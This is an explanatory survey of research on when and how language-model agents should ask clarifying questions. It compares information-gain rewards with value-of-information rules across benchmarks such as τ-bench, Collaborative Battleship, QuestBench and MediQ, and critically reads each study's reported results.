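Deng and colleagues took 2,676 decision points from 500 conversations with shop customers. They trained the clarifier but not the agent, using DAPO, a variant of GRPO that allows larger increases in the probability of unlikely outputs. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model simulated the strict customer during training, and an 8-billion-parameter one simulated the cooperative customer in the tests.

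### Fewer questions and slightly more success

In the main test, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent attempted 115 new shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. Success rates are percentages, and the average weights the two domains equally.

| Clarifier | Shop | Airline | Average | Clarifications per task | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 0 | 24.2 |
| Untrained | 16.5 | 13.3 | 14.9 | 4.2 | 28.1 |
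| Trained on a judge's scores | 18.3 | 8.0 | 13.2 | 2.9 | 29.6 |
| Trained on the log-probability after the answer | 15.6 | 10.0 | 12.8 | 2.4 | 29.2 |
| Trained on the gain | 18.3 | 17.3 | 17.8 | 1.3 | 25.1 |

Training most clearly reduced the number of clarifications, from 4.2 to 1.3 per task. The untrained clarifier asked often without helping the agent. A clarifier trained instead on a language model's ratings of its questions' quality did as well on shop tasks but much worse on airline tasks. A judge can evidently rate a question highly even when the question doesn't obtain the missing fact.

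The improvement in success is small. The trained clarifier solved about two more of the 115 shop tasks and one or two more of the 50 airline tasks than no clarifier, which could be chance. However, training also raised average success with two other clarifiers, from 14.8% to 17.2% with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and from 15.7% to 19.4% with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.

The clarifier in the fourth row of the table was rewarded with the goal's log-probability after the answer, without subtracting the log-probability before the question. All eight attempts share the same history, so the subtracted term is the same for each and cancels when training compares their rewards. Leaving it out should therefore change nothing, unless this version scored silence differently. The five-point difference may come from the treatment of silence or from variation between training runs, so it is weak evidence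 that the subtraction itself matters.

Deng and colleagues also tried much larger models as clarifiers, without training them. The best of these, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged 18.1% with 3.9 clarifications per task. The small trained model came within 0.3 points of it while asking a third as many questions.

Neither clarifier had much room to improve the result. Even when the customer stated the whole request in the first message, the agent solved only 18.0% of the tasks on average, so most of its failures must have had causes other than missing information. On airline tasks, the agent did slightly better with the clarifier (17.3%) than with the complete first message (16%). Deng and colleagues suggest that the agent copes better when information arrives in small pieces, but the difference is less than one task.

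### Other agents and an unfamiliar domain

A stronger agent should make better use of the answers. Deng and colleagues paired the same trained clarifier with five agents, without further training, and compared it with an untrained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 clarifier. The table gives average success in percent.

| Agent | No clarifier | Untrained 8B clarifier | Trained 1.7B clarifier | Clarifications, untrained | Clarifications, trained |
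|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.4 | 11.9 | 17.8 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.7 | 15.9 | 21.2 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.7 | 34.0 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.3 | 39.6 | 39.7 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| GLM-4-32B | 15.0 | 13.5 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The trained clarifier helped all five agents, while the untrained one made four of them worse. Average success rose from 23.6% without a clarifier to 27.0% with the trained one. (Deng and colleagues report 27.3%, an improvement of 3.7 points, but their five rows average 27.0%.) Conversations became only 0.3 steps longer on average. With Qwen3-32B they were 4.5 steps shorter, probably because an early answer prevented a series of mistaken tool calls.

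The clarifier had trained only on shop conversations, so the airline tasks test whether it learned something general. Across the five agents, success rose from 24.5% to 29.9% on airline tasks, compared with a rise from 22.8% to 24.2% on shop tasks. The clarifier therefore learned more than which details shop customers leave out. Nearly half of the airline improvement came from DeepSeek-V3.2, which gained 12 points with the trained clarifier and 10 with the untrained one. The other four agents gained between 2 and 6 points, or one to three tasks each.

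### Limiting the number of questions

Deng and colleagues also varied the maximum number of clarifications per task. A limit of two shortened conversations from 24.2 steps to 22.1 but didn't improve success. At higher limits, average success rose from about 15% to over 21%, then levelled off or fell. The decline was clearest on airline tasks. Beyond a limit of 16, conversations became longer without more successes, and Deng and colleagues think the extra exchanges distracted the agent.

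The peak of over 21% is higher than the 17.8% the clarifier reached when it could decide whether to ask and averaged 1.3 questions. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because this test forced the clarifier to generate questions. Still, they suggest that the trained clarifier sometimes didn't ask a question when one would have helped.

The questions can also come too late. In one case, an airline customer wanted an upgrade for "up to $600", and it was unclear whether the limit applied to the upgrade or to the total price. The clarifier asked the right question, but only after the agent had bought the upgrade without the customer's consent. Because the clarifier acts only after a tool call, it can't prevent a mistake in that call.

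### Facts that the customer doesn't need to supply

Much of what an agent doesn't know is in the company's records. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, classified 19,022 moments in τ-bench conversations and found that 89.1% of the missing information was of this kind, such as a booking's status or an airline's rules, while 10.9% concerned what the customer wanted. A clarifier that can only question the customer may ask for a ticket number that the agent could look up.

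Their method, PROUR, decides first where to look. A model proposes five readings of the customer's goal and estimates the probabilities of the agent's next action under each one. The program then calculates

uncertainty about the customer = H(next action) − average over readings of H(next action, given the reading)

This is the second formula for EIG, with the next action in place of the answer. It is large when different readings of the request lead to different actions, so the system asks the customer. For example, only the customer can explain what she means by a "later" flight. If the choice of reading makes no difference but the next action is still uncertain under each one, the second term is large and the system checks the records instead.

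A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model writes both kinds of question. Li and colleagues trained it with Deng and colleagues' reward, but for questions about the records, they used the correct next action as the target instead of the customer's goal. The table gives average success with the Qwen3-8B agent on the same numbers of shop and airline tasks.

| Method | Success | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
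| Agent alone | 17.4% | 28.9 |
| Deng and colleagues' clarifier | 22.9% | 23.6 |
| Ask-before-Plan, an earlier clarification method | 23.6% | 23.5 |
| PROUR with an untrained question writer | 22.5% | 27.5 |
| PROUR with the trained question writer | 28.2% | 21.3 |

These results are useful independent evidence for the original clarifier, which improved success by 5.5 points here, compared with 2.4 in Deng and colleagues' own test. But the clarifier did no better than Ask-before-Plan, which doesn't use an information reward. The last two rows differ only in how the question writer was trained, so they show the effect of the reward more directly. A prompted DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the same role reached 28.8%, so a more capable model could fill the role without the training. PROUR also led on three sets of tasks from τ³-bench, a newer version of the benchmark, with 29.0% against 24.3% for Deng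 and colleagues' clarifier.

### Questions that users can't answer

A question can also fail because the user doesn't know the answer. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this with reports of real software faults, using GPT-5 to remove details such as the error message or the steps that led to the fault. A 36-billion-parameter coding agent fixed 43.8% of the faults with the full reports and 23.7% with the shortened ones.

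The person who reported a fault can usually copy an error message, but she probably doesn't know the internal state of the program's cache, even if that would identify the fault at once. A complete calculation of EIG would include the chance that she replies "I don't know", and so would give a question about the cache a low score. Kobalczyk and colleagues leave such replies out of their model for simplicity. A reward for realised gain accounts for them only if the simulated user's knowledge has realistic limits.

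Vijayvargiya and colleagues reward these properties directly. Their 8-billion-parameter clarifier, CLARITI, gets a higher reward for requesting the kinds of information that most affected the agent's success, especially error messages. It also gets a reward for asking questions that the full report can answer and for not repeating itself. With CLARITI's help, the agent fixed 36.8% of the faults, about as many as with GPT-5 as the clarifier. CLARITI asked 3.0 questions per report, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. The study doesn't include a clarifier trained on information gain, so it can't show which reward is better. It also makes the generous assumption that users could supply everything in the full report.

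### Scoring questions by the decision

None of the gain rewards above accounts for how much a missing detail matters. *Closing the Expression Gap in LLM Instructions via Socratic Questioning* (2025) trains a model to find out what diagram a user wants. Its reward adds up the fall in entropy over attributes such as layout and the number of components, so an attribute that varies widely between diagrams counts for more, whether or not the user cares about it.

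Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, score questions by how much they should improve the agent's next decision. In their method, SAGE-Agent, a hypothesis is a possible tool call, including its arguments, such as the date and destination of a flight. If an argument is missing and has ten permitted values, each value gets a probability of one in ten. The program multiplies the probabilities of all the arguments to get the probability that the whole call is right. The value of a question is

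value = average over answers of the best call's probability after the answer − the best call's probability now

Suppose four calls are equally likely. A question that splits them evenly raises the best call's probability from 25% to 50%, so its value is 0.25. A question about a single call has the same value. One time in four the answer is "yes" and the agent is certain. Otherwise it has a one in three chance of guessing right, so its overall chance is again 50%. The even split has a higher EIG (1 bit, compared with 0.81) because it leaves the agent better placed to ask another question. Suri and colleagues' score measures only how well the agent could act immediately.

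SAGE-Agent subtracts 0.5 from a question's score for every earlier question about the same argument. It stops asking when the highest remaining score is less than a tenth of the best call's probability. Suri and colleagues compared it with active task disambiguation on ClarifyBench, their own collection of tasks such as booking travel and editing documents. The table gives results with GPT-4o. Coverage is the percentage of tool calls with the right arguments.

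| Method | Coverage, unclear requests | Questions, unclear requests | Questions, clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, with a tool for asking | 42.9 | 2.68 | 2.15 |
| Active task disambiguation | 45.6 | 3.42 | 2.94 |
| Prompting, with descriptions of the tools' arguments | 55.7 | 2.56 | 2.10 |
| SAGE-Agent | 59.7 | 1.39 | 1.08 |

SAGE-Agent made more correct calls than active task disambiguation with less than half as many questions. But the methods differ in more than the score, since active task disambiguation has no stopping rule of its own and doesn't use the list of permitted arguments. Giving the prompted model that list accounts for most of the difference in coverage. Adding the penalty for repeated questions reduced the number of questions by 18% to 27%, while coverage stayed nearly the same. SAGE-Agent still asked about one question per request when nothing was missing.

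Suri and colleagues also used these probabilities in training. In the When2Call tasks, the model must choose whether to ask a question, call a tool, answer directly or decline. The reward for a tool call is multiplied by the best call's probability p, and the reward for a question by 1 − p, so the reward for a question is highest when no call is likely to be right. Training with GRPO on these weighted rewards raised accuracy from 36.5% to 65.2% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and from 36.7% to 62.9% for the 7-billion-parameter version. With the same rewards unweighted, the larger model reached only 45.1%. Suri and colleagues report the best of three runs for each setting, so the exact figures are optimistic. The weighting doesn't depend on the question's content, so this reward trains the model's choice between asking and acting but not the quality of its questions.

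## When is a question worth asking?

Expected information gain can rank questions, but no question can score lower than asking nothing. For a questioner who updates by Bayes' rule, it is the average divergence between the belief after the answer and the belief before it, which is never negative. A single answer can still increase uncertainty. If a surprising reply lowers a model's confidence in one of two readings of a request from 90% to 50%, entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. But the other possible replies must then raise that confidence on average, and the average entropy across all replies can't rise.

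Asking nothing has an expected information gain (EIG) of zero, so any even slightly relevant question scores higher, as happened with Deng and colleagues' clarifier. A designer who wants the model to stop asking has to add a threshold or a penalty for each question, and EIG doesn't determine how large either should be.

### What an answer is worth

Decision theory measures a question by what the answer does for the decision that follows. SAGE-Agent's score does this for tool calls. The general measure, the *value of information*, is

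value = average over answers of the best act's expected payoff given the answer − the best act's expected payoff now

A question is worth asking when the expected value of its answer exceeds the cost of asking. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out this idea in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Ronald Howard developed it in *Information Value Theory* (1966). *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes their definitions of value. Raiffa and Schlaifer used the rise in expected utility, and Howard used the highest price a person should pay for the answer. The two can differ for people who dislike risk. The examples below avoid this difference by measuring payoffs and costs in the same units and averaging them.

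Suppose an assistant has to choose between two fonts for a document and has no idea which one the user prefers. The right font is worth 1 to the user and the wrong one 0.98. Choosing at random has an average value of 0.99, and choosing after a reliable answer has a value of 1, so the answer is worth 0.01. If the time and attention a question takes are worth 0.1 to the user, the assistant should pick a font without asking.

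Now suppose the assistant is 95% confident that the user wants it to delete a folder. The reward for deleting is 1 if the user wants the folder deleted and −100 if not, and the reward for leaving it alone is 0. Deleting without asking has an average reward of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05, so the best choice without asking is to leave the folder alone. If the assistant asks, it will delete the folder 95% of the time and leave it alone otherwise, for an average reward of 0.95.

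| | Choice of font | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the likelier reading | 50% | 95% |
| EIG of asking the user | 1 bit | 0.29 bits |
| Best expected payoff without the answer | 0.99 | 0 |
| Expected payoff with the answer | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Value of information | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Value minus the cost of 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.85 |

No threshold on EIG gets both cases right, because any threshold low enough to allow the question about the folder would also allow the question about the font, which has more than three times the EIG.

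The value of asking about the folder depends on the assistant's confidence p that the user wants it deleted. If p is below about 99%, the assistant wouldn't delete the folder without asking, so the question is worth p because it lets the assistant do the job. Above that, the assistant would delete the folder anyway, and the question is worth 100(1 − p) because it can prevent a mistaken deletion. Asking is therefore worthwhile when p is between 10% and 99.9%. In the font case, asking is never worthwhile because its value can't exceed 0.01.

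An answer has no value in this sense if it can't change the decision. Suppose the assistant, still 95% confident, asks whether the user has opened the folder this year. A "no" would raise its confidence to 98% and a "yes" would lower it to 80%. The question has an EIG of 0.05 bits, but its value is zero because the assistant would leave the folder alone after either answer.

Valuing questions one at a time can be misleading here, as it was for EIG. If a second question of the same kind also got a "no", confidence would reach 99.2%, and deleting would become the better choice. Together, the two questions are worth about 0.15 before costs, although the first alone is worth nothing. Asking the user directly would still be much better.

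An answer can also be valuable because it gives permission, even if it doesn't change what the assistant believes. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) includes authorisation in its calculation of an answer's value. For example, an assistant may be certain that a user would approve a payment but still need her permission to make it.

### When information gain is a good substitute

The two measures coincide exactly for one kind of payoff. Suppose the final act is to state a probability for every hypothesis, and the payoff is the logarithm of the probability given to the truth. The best act is then to state one's actual belief, and its expected payoff is minus the entropy of that belief. The value of information becomes

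value = −(average entropy after the answer) + entropy now = EIG

*Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979) starts from the problem that scientists can't normally be expected to have a clear idea of an experiment's utility, which makes it hard to design experiments by their payoff. Scoring an experiment by information avoids having to specify what the knowledge is for. This justification is less convincing for a user who wants a folder deleted, because that user has a definite purpose.

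EIG and decision value also rank two questions in the same order when one answer reveals everything that the other would. Learning that the hidden animal is a fox settles whether it is a mammal, so asking for its name can't have less EIG or decision value than asking whether it is a mammal. In many pairs, though, each question reveals something that the other doesn't, as with a question about birds and one about hooves.

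In guessing games, EIG is usually a good guide to choosing questions even though the payoffs aren't logarithmic. All wrong guesses are equally bad, and the player can ask again before guessing, so splitting the possibilities evenly is a sensible way to prepare. Grand and colleagues tested a version of the board game *Guess Who?* with 100 characters, eight yes/no questions and a single guess. Asking carried no penalty and guessing early had no advantage, so they had every player use all eight questions, and no player had to decide whether to ask. Choosing questions by EIG and calculating the most probable character raised GPT-4o's success from 61.7% to 90.0%.

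### Confident mistakes

Value of information improves on EIG by including the stakes, but both depend on the questioner's own beliefs. Suppose the user wants to keep the folder, but the assistant is 99.9% sure they want it deleted. The EIG of asking is about 0.01 bits, and the value of asking is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. That doesn't exceed the cost of asking, so the assistant deletes the folder and loses 100. The assistant calculated correctly, but it was so sure the answer would be "yes" that it undervalued a question whose answer would have prevented the loss.

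Higher stakes can partly compensate for overconfidence. If the penalty for a wrong deletion were 1,000, asking would be worth about 1 at the same level of confidence, and the assistant would ask, even though the question's EIG would still be 0.01 bits. But no finite penalty helps an assistant that gives the correct reading a probability of zero or never thinks of it.

Overconfidence can do a lot of damage even when the assistant is usually right. Suppose an assistant reports 99.9% confidence in many such cases but is right in 95% of them. Deleting without asking loses an average of 4.05 per case, while asking first gains 0.85 after subtracting the penalty for asking.

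Language models have this problem. BED-LLM has to correct for a model's tendency to favour a few hypotheses too heavily, and Choudhury and colleagues found that this overconfidence worsens as a conversation gets longer. Their corrections help choose questions, but they don't ensure that the probabilities are accurate enough for deciding whether to delete a folder.

Accurate confidence wouldn't be enough either if the model didn't act on it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers in tasks where models could decline to answer. At high penalties, the models should usually have declined, but they kept answering broadly and their average scores became strongly negative. A policy that took the penalty into account would have avoided much of this loss by declining more often.

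### Machines that are unsure what people want

An assistant's uncertainty about its user is useful as well as inconvenient, because it gives the assistant a reason to consult her. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a formal model of how a machine should help a person. In this model, now usually called an *assistance game*, a person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ that describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the robot has only a belief about it.

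The robot and the person share the same reward, so the robot benefits from learning θ and the person benefits from teaching it. The designers don't have to add a separate reward for asking or learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the robot and the person coordinate perfectly, the robot's best behaviour depends only on the state of the world and its current belief about θ.

In one example, a robot makes office supplies for a person. It can produce 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, making 90 of one item is worth 45 on average. Making 50 of each is always worth 50, so the robot should do that.

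If the robot could ask "Do you prefer paperclips?", it would make 90 of the preferred item, worth 67.5 on average, so the answer is worth 17.5. Learning θ exactly would raise the average only to 67.8, even though specifying it can take arbitrarily many bits. The one-bit answer provides more than 98% of the value of knowing θ, so a robot that kept asking until it knew θ precisely would waste the person's time.

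In the paper's example, the robot asks no questions and learns by watching a person make two items. If she were working alone, she would make two of whichever item she prefers. If she is nearly indifferent, with θ between about 0.45 and 0.55, it is better to make one of each. She loses a little on her own two items, but the robot learns that it should make 50 of each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show more generally that doing what an expert would do alone isn't always the best way to teach. People may therefore volunteer information that a robot would otherwise have to request.

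The less uncertain the robot is about θ, the less incentive it has to consult the person. A robot wrongly certain that θ is close to 1 would make 90 paperclips without asking. A designer who uses this model to make machines cautious has to give them beliefs that allow for what people might want.

Listing every possible goal is difficult outside small examples. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier studies of assistance games used small grid worlds and around ten or fewer reward parameters. Its own environment has about 10^400 possible goals. Requests in ordinary language also have too many possible goals to list.

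### Ranking questions by usefulness

Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, applied the value of information to language well before current assistants existed. They worked with StackExchange, a network of websites where people post technical problems and others often ask for missing details. Their system ranks the questions that someone might ask about a new post by

value(question) = Σ P(answer | post, question) × U(post with the answer)

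with the sum running over possible answers. U measures how much more complete the answer would make the post. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" should rank above a question that lists an exact version and processor type, since a "no" to that would be of little help.

The system took its candidates from the ten most similar posts in a collection of 77,097, each with a question and an answer. Neural networks estimated the probability and the usefulness of each answer. Ten experts, working in pairs, judged the candidates for 500 posts. At least one expert considered the system's top choice best in 27.7% of cases, compared with 25.2% for a neural network that had the same information but didn't use the value formula, and 17.5% for random choice.

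The improvement was small, and it depended on the candidates including the question actually asked about the post. When Rao and Daumé removed that question, the differences between the neural models were no longer statistically significant. The experts also agreed little on the single best question, scoring 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The formula looks like an expected payoff, but it measures how complete a post is rather than how well a decision turns out. The networks learned usefulness from examples that labeled the answer a person actually gave as useful and answers to other posts' questions as not useful. The system also has no penalty for asking and no option to ask nothing, so it could recommend a question about a post that was already clear.

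### Asking or shooting in Battleship

Grand and colleagues' game, Collaborative Battleship, includes that option. One player, the Captain, sees a covered board of 64 tiles that hides four ships, each two to five tiles long. On every turn, the Captain either shoots at a tile or asks a yes/no question of the other player, the Spotter, who sees the whole board. The Captain gets at most 15 questions and 40 shots.

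The 42 people in the study played in 21 pairs, swapping roles over six games, for a total of 126. They earned 20 cents for every hit and lost 10 cents for every miss. Grand and colleagues measured success with a targeting score from 0 to 1, which combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship tiles found. Pairs that asked more questions had higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.68. This may be partly because more attentive pairs both asked more questions and scored higher.

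For language models, the researchers wrote a program that keeps a sample of boards that fit the shots and answers so far. It can take over three of the Captain's tasks. It chooses the question with the highest EIG from the model's suggestions, shoots at the tile most likely to contain a ship, and decides between the two. The program asks if

0.95 × average best hit probability after the answer > best hit probability now

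Suppose the best tile has a 40% chance of being a hit. If the answer to a question would raise the best chance to 43% on average, the program asks, because 0.95 × 43% = 40.9%, which is more than 40%. If the answer would raise it only to 42%, the program shoots, because 0.95 × 42% = 39.9%. This is a value-of-information rule in which a hit is the reward and the factor of 0.95 penalizes waiting.

Every model played 54 games with GPT-5 as the Spotter. The table also includes a program that never asks questions and always shoots at the most probable tile.

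| Captain | Targeting score | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.615 | 8.2 |
| Program that never asks | 0.614 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout alone | 0.367 | 14.9 |
| with questions chosen by EIG | 0.393 | 14.8 |
| with calculated shots as well | 0.741 | 13.9 |
| with the ask-or-shoot rule as well | 0.764 | 15.0 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.450 | 14.1 |
| with questions chosen by EIG | 0.471 | 14.3 |
| with calculated shots as well | 0.753 | 11.6 |
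| with the ask-or-shoot rule as well | 0.782 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5 alone | 0.716 | 8.0 |

Choosing better questions barely helped the two weaker models until the program also chose their shots. The average EIG of Llama 4 Scout's questions rose from 0.24 to 0.47 bits, but its targeting score rose by only 0.03. These models evidently didn't use the answers to choose better shots. With all three parts of the program, both models did better than people on the same board in more than 80% of comparisons, and better than GPT-5 in about two thirds.

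People scored almost exactly as high as the program that never asks questions. Their questions still helped them, since few people could calculate the probability of a hit for every tile, and the answers apparently made up for their less exact reasoning.

The ask-or-shoot rule added 0.02 to 0.03 to the targeting score. Without it, Llama 4 Scout tended to use its questions at the start of the game. With it, the model saved some for later, as people and GPT-5 did. However, the models used nearly all 15 questions when following the rule. GPT-4o asked 3.4 more per game than it did without the rule, so its improvement could come from having more answers rather than from better timing.

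The rule leads to frequent questions because the scoring penalizes misses but not questions. This makes the game a good test of when to use a limited supply of questions, but a weak test of when a question isn't worth a person's time.

### Putting a price on questions

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested the full rule with an explicit penalty per question. A language model estimates the probability of each hypothesis, predicts the possible answers and re-estimates the probabilities after each one. A program then calculates the value of every candidate question, subtracts the penalty and stops when no result is positive. In one task, the model had to identify one of 100 animals, for a payoff of 1, or one of 15 diseases, for a payoff of 10. At the same penalty, the rule led to more questions about diseases because a correct diagnosis was worth more.

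The table shows the rewards for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on this task, after subtracting a penalty for the questions asked. Dong and colleagues compared the rule with methods that asked a fixed number of questions or stopped at a chosen level of confidence. They tried nine settings of these methods and report the best one for each penalty size.

| Price per question | Value-of-information rule | Best other method |
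|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asks) |

The rule did best when the penalty per question was low, and it needed no tuning, which is an advantage because the best settings for the other methods changed with the penalty. At a penalty of 0.20, however, it did worse than asking nothing. If the model's estimates had been accurate, every question would have had a positive expected return, and the rule should have averaged at least as much as acting immediately. The model must have overestimated the value of the answers, unless the loss was due to chance. Dong and colleagues found that the models' confidence was reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases, where the payoffs were larger. Across all their tasks, the rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

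*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares its method, REVOIR, more directly with EIG. REVOIR treats the conversation as an assistance game. The model lists possible intentions, simulates the user's answers and scores the response it would then give under each intention. The researchers also built a version that maximises EIG minus a penalty for sending messages, and another that asks questions until entropy has fallen far enough.

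On ambiguous factual questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, these alternatives answered about as accurately but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. The extra questions reduced uncertainty that hardly affected the final answer.

REVOIR also did well on ADAPT, a benchmark in which an assistant prepares meals for someone with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With examples of other users in its prompt, it satisfied 56.0% of new users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Even a method that always asked scored about six percentage points lower than REVOIR. REVOIR both tracks its beliefs explicitly and calculates the value of questions, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from its rule for when to stop asking.

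When to ask also depends on whether a mistake can be corrected. A user who dislikes a font can have the assistant change it, but she can't recover a deleted folder that has no backup. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allowed the simulated user to correct a wrong answer, REVOIR with Llama-3.1-8B asked fewer questions, and it needed fewer questions and corrections in total than every other method they compared.

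All of these rules have a program compare the payoffs, which seems wise. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) gave seven models the option of consulting an expert in exchange for a score deduction. All seven sometimes did so even when a correct expert answer would score less than a wrong answer of their own. Several models asked for help more often after the researchers introduced the deduction. Yet all seven could compare the same numbers correctly in a separate task. Making the comparison outside the model recovered gains that the models' own decisions had missed.

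Training can also account for decision value without calculating it explicitly. If the reward is the payoff of the final act minus a penalty for each question, then asking yields a higher average reward than acting immediately exactly when the value of information, given how well the model uses answers, exceeds the penalty. With the payoffs above, asking about the font averages 0.90 and choosing at random averages 0.99, while asking about the folder averages 0.85 and deleting it immediately averages −4.05. Delta-Belief-RL and ASIG already penalize each turn, and Suri and colleagues weight their rewards by the chance that acting would be right. But a model can learn to act without asking only if its training includes requests like the one about the font, and almost every game of twenty questions begins with a question worth asking.

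## Does learning to ask better questions teach a model when to ask?

A game of twenty questions begins with a hidden target, so the model always needs to ask at least one question. In ASIG, the model is prompted at every turn to generate the best question, and even a guess is phrased as a question. Training therefore compares questions with each other, but never with a direct reply.

Asking questions can be divided into three skills. *Asking well* is choosing an informative question after deciding to ask one. *Stopping in time* is recognising that the answers so far are enough to act on. *Noticing* is recognising at the start that a request lacks something important.

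Twenty questions trains a model to ask good questions. It also gives some practice in deciding when to stop asking and start guessing. But a wrong guess in the game uses up only one turn. When two animals remain, naming one of them is the best move even though it is wrong half the time, while a doctor with two possible diagnoses should usually find out more before treating the patient. The game also gives no practice in noticing that a question is needed.

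A test of whether a model notices unclear requests must include clear ones too. *Selectivity* is the rate at which the model asks questions on unclear requests minus the rate on clear ones. A model that asks about every request will ask about all the unclear ones, but its selectivity is zero, the same as that of a model that never asks.

### Finding the right question and noticing the gap

Even without special training, a model can be good at choosing a question or at knowing when to ask one without being good at both. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) takes problems from logic, planning and school mathematics and removes one fact needed to solve each. The model then picks a question from a list. For example, if Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the problem is to find how many she has now, the right question is how many she had at the start. In a separate test, the model was given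 a mix of complete and incomplete problems and told to solve each one or reply "not sure".

The table shows results for mathematics problems written as equations. The F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 100, combines the share of incomplete problems that the model flagged with the share of its flags that were right.

| Model | Picked the right question | F1 for spotting incomplete problems |
|---|---|---|
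| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 97% | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 30 |
| GPT-4o, prompted to reason step by step | 99% | 84 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to reason step by step | 74% | 97 |
| Flagging at random | | 43 |

Gemini almost always found the missing value when it had to choose a question, yet it was worse than random flagging at spotting incomplete problems. Claude showed the reverse pattern when it reasoned step by step. Across all models, the rank correlation between the two abilities was 0.29 for equations, 0.26 for word problems, 0.11 for planning and 0.09 for logic. These correlations may be low partly because of noise, since the researchers compared results on individual problems, with only a few attempts at each. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are out of date.

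Recognising a gap doesn't guarantee that a model will ask about it, either. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found that models often identified a question as ambiguous when prompted to judge it, but overwhelmingly answered directly when the task was just to answer. Adding retrieved documents to the prompt made them even less likely to ask.

A reward for good questions can't score a model's choice to answer immediately unless training also includes not asking as an option. Games of twenty questions lack that option, but Deng and colleagues included it, and their clarifier learned to ask far less often.

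### From twenty questions to medical interviews

Hartmann and colleagues trained their ASIG models only on the game of twenty questions, then tested them on the MediQ benchmark. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turns medical exam questions into interviews. The model playing the doctor sees a multiple-choice question and the patient's age, gender and main complaint. A simulated patient has the rest of the record.

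Before each question, an *abstention module* prompts the model to assess whether it has enough information to answer. Depending on the version, the model replies yes or no, gives a number between 0 and 1, or rates its confidence on a five-point scale. A fixed threshold turns the number or rating into a decision. If the model is confident enough, it answers and the interview ends. Otherwise it asks another question.

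The decision to ask or answer had a large effect on accuracy in the original study, which used models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3. Prompting a model to choose freely lowered accuracy by 11.3% compared with answering from the initial information alone. Better ways of estimating confidence then raised accuracy by 22.3%.

Hartmann and colleagues report how often their models chose to answer and were wrong (overconfidence), and how often they kept asking when they could already have answered correctly (underconfidence). The table's second and third rows give these rates as percentages of all interviews. The other rows are derived by subtraction from the total accuracy, assuming that underconfidence means the model ran out of questions and then answered correctly. Under this assumption, the calculation reproduces the published accuracy of voluntary answers.

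| How the interview ended | 7B, untrained | 7B, ASIG | 14B, untrained | 14B, ASIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer by choice | 36.1 | 35.9 | 37.6 | 37.8 |
| Wrong answer by choice | 36.1 | 33.4 | 20.7 | 22.2 |
| Right answer after running out of questions | 10.6 | 11.7 | 16.5 | 16.4 |
| Wrong answer after running out of questions | 17.2 | 19.0 | 25.2 | 23.6 |

After training, the 7-billion-parameter model answered by choice in 69.3% of interviews, down from 72.2%. Nearly all of this reduction was in wrong answers, so the model seems to have held back mostly when it should have. But many of the longer interviews also ended in a wrong answer, so total accuracy rose only from 46.7% to 47.6%.

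The 14-billion-parameter model instead answered by choice slightly more often, and most of the additional answers were wrong. Its total accuracy stayed at about 54%.

All of these differences could be due to chance. Even if Hartmann and colleagues used all 1,273 cases in MediQ's larger test set, each overconfidence rate would have a standard error of more than one percentage point.

Hartmann and colleagues suggest that the smaller model got better at judging when to answer because it had learned to make more deliberate guesses in twenty questions. This is hard to reconcile with the results, because the model had learned to name targets earlier in the game but committed to an answer less often in the interviews.

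MediQ mainly tests when a model stops asking questions. Every interview begins with so little information that a first question is nearly always justified, and the model then uses the abstention module at every turn to decide whether to ask another question or answer. Because no case is complete from the start, a model that always asks at least one question is not penalized for it.

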